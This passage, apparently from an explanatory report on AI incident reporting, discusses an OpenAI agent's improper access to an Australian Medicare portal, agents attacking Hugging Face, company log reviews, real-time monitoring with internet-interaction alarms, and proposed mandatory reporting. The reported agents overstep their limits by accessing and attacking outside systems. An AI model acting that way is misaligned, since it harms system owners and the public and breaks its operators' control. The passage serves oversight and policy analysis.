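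The Medicare case shows another advantage. If the agent did fail at the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Services Australia, only OpenAI's log contained the whole sequence, since neither body's log did.

Although OpenAI had the evidence, it took about 54 days to find the incident, in a retrospective review of what it described as billions of runs, and another 29 days to send the email. The review began only after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic carried out a similar search after that attack. Infobae reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar case on Australian sites. A company's search of its own logs is useful evidence, but outsiders can't easily check how thorough it was.

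OpenAI has since moved from retrospective to live checks. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected interactions with the internet. He said this allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days for Medicare, but it is only one case and the account is OpenAI's own.

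Voluntary sharing may not go much further. An interviewee in the study by Bollinger and colleagues thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data freely, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it. Australia's government now plans to require AI companies to report incidents rapidly and accept independent evaluations of their models. A new regulator could impose penalties. The announcement did not set a deadline for reports or define when a model counts as out of control.

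A report's content and destination matter as well as its speed. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities to hear of it. Services Australia took five days after the email arrived to confirm the vulnerability. An API owner needs at least the calls' times, source addresses and endpoints to find them in its log. If the operator also attaches an identifier to every request, as the clinic's agent does, the owner can find the right log entries directly.
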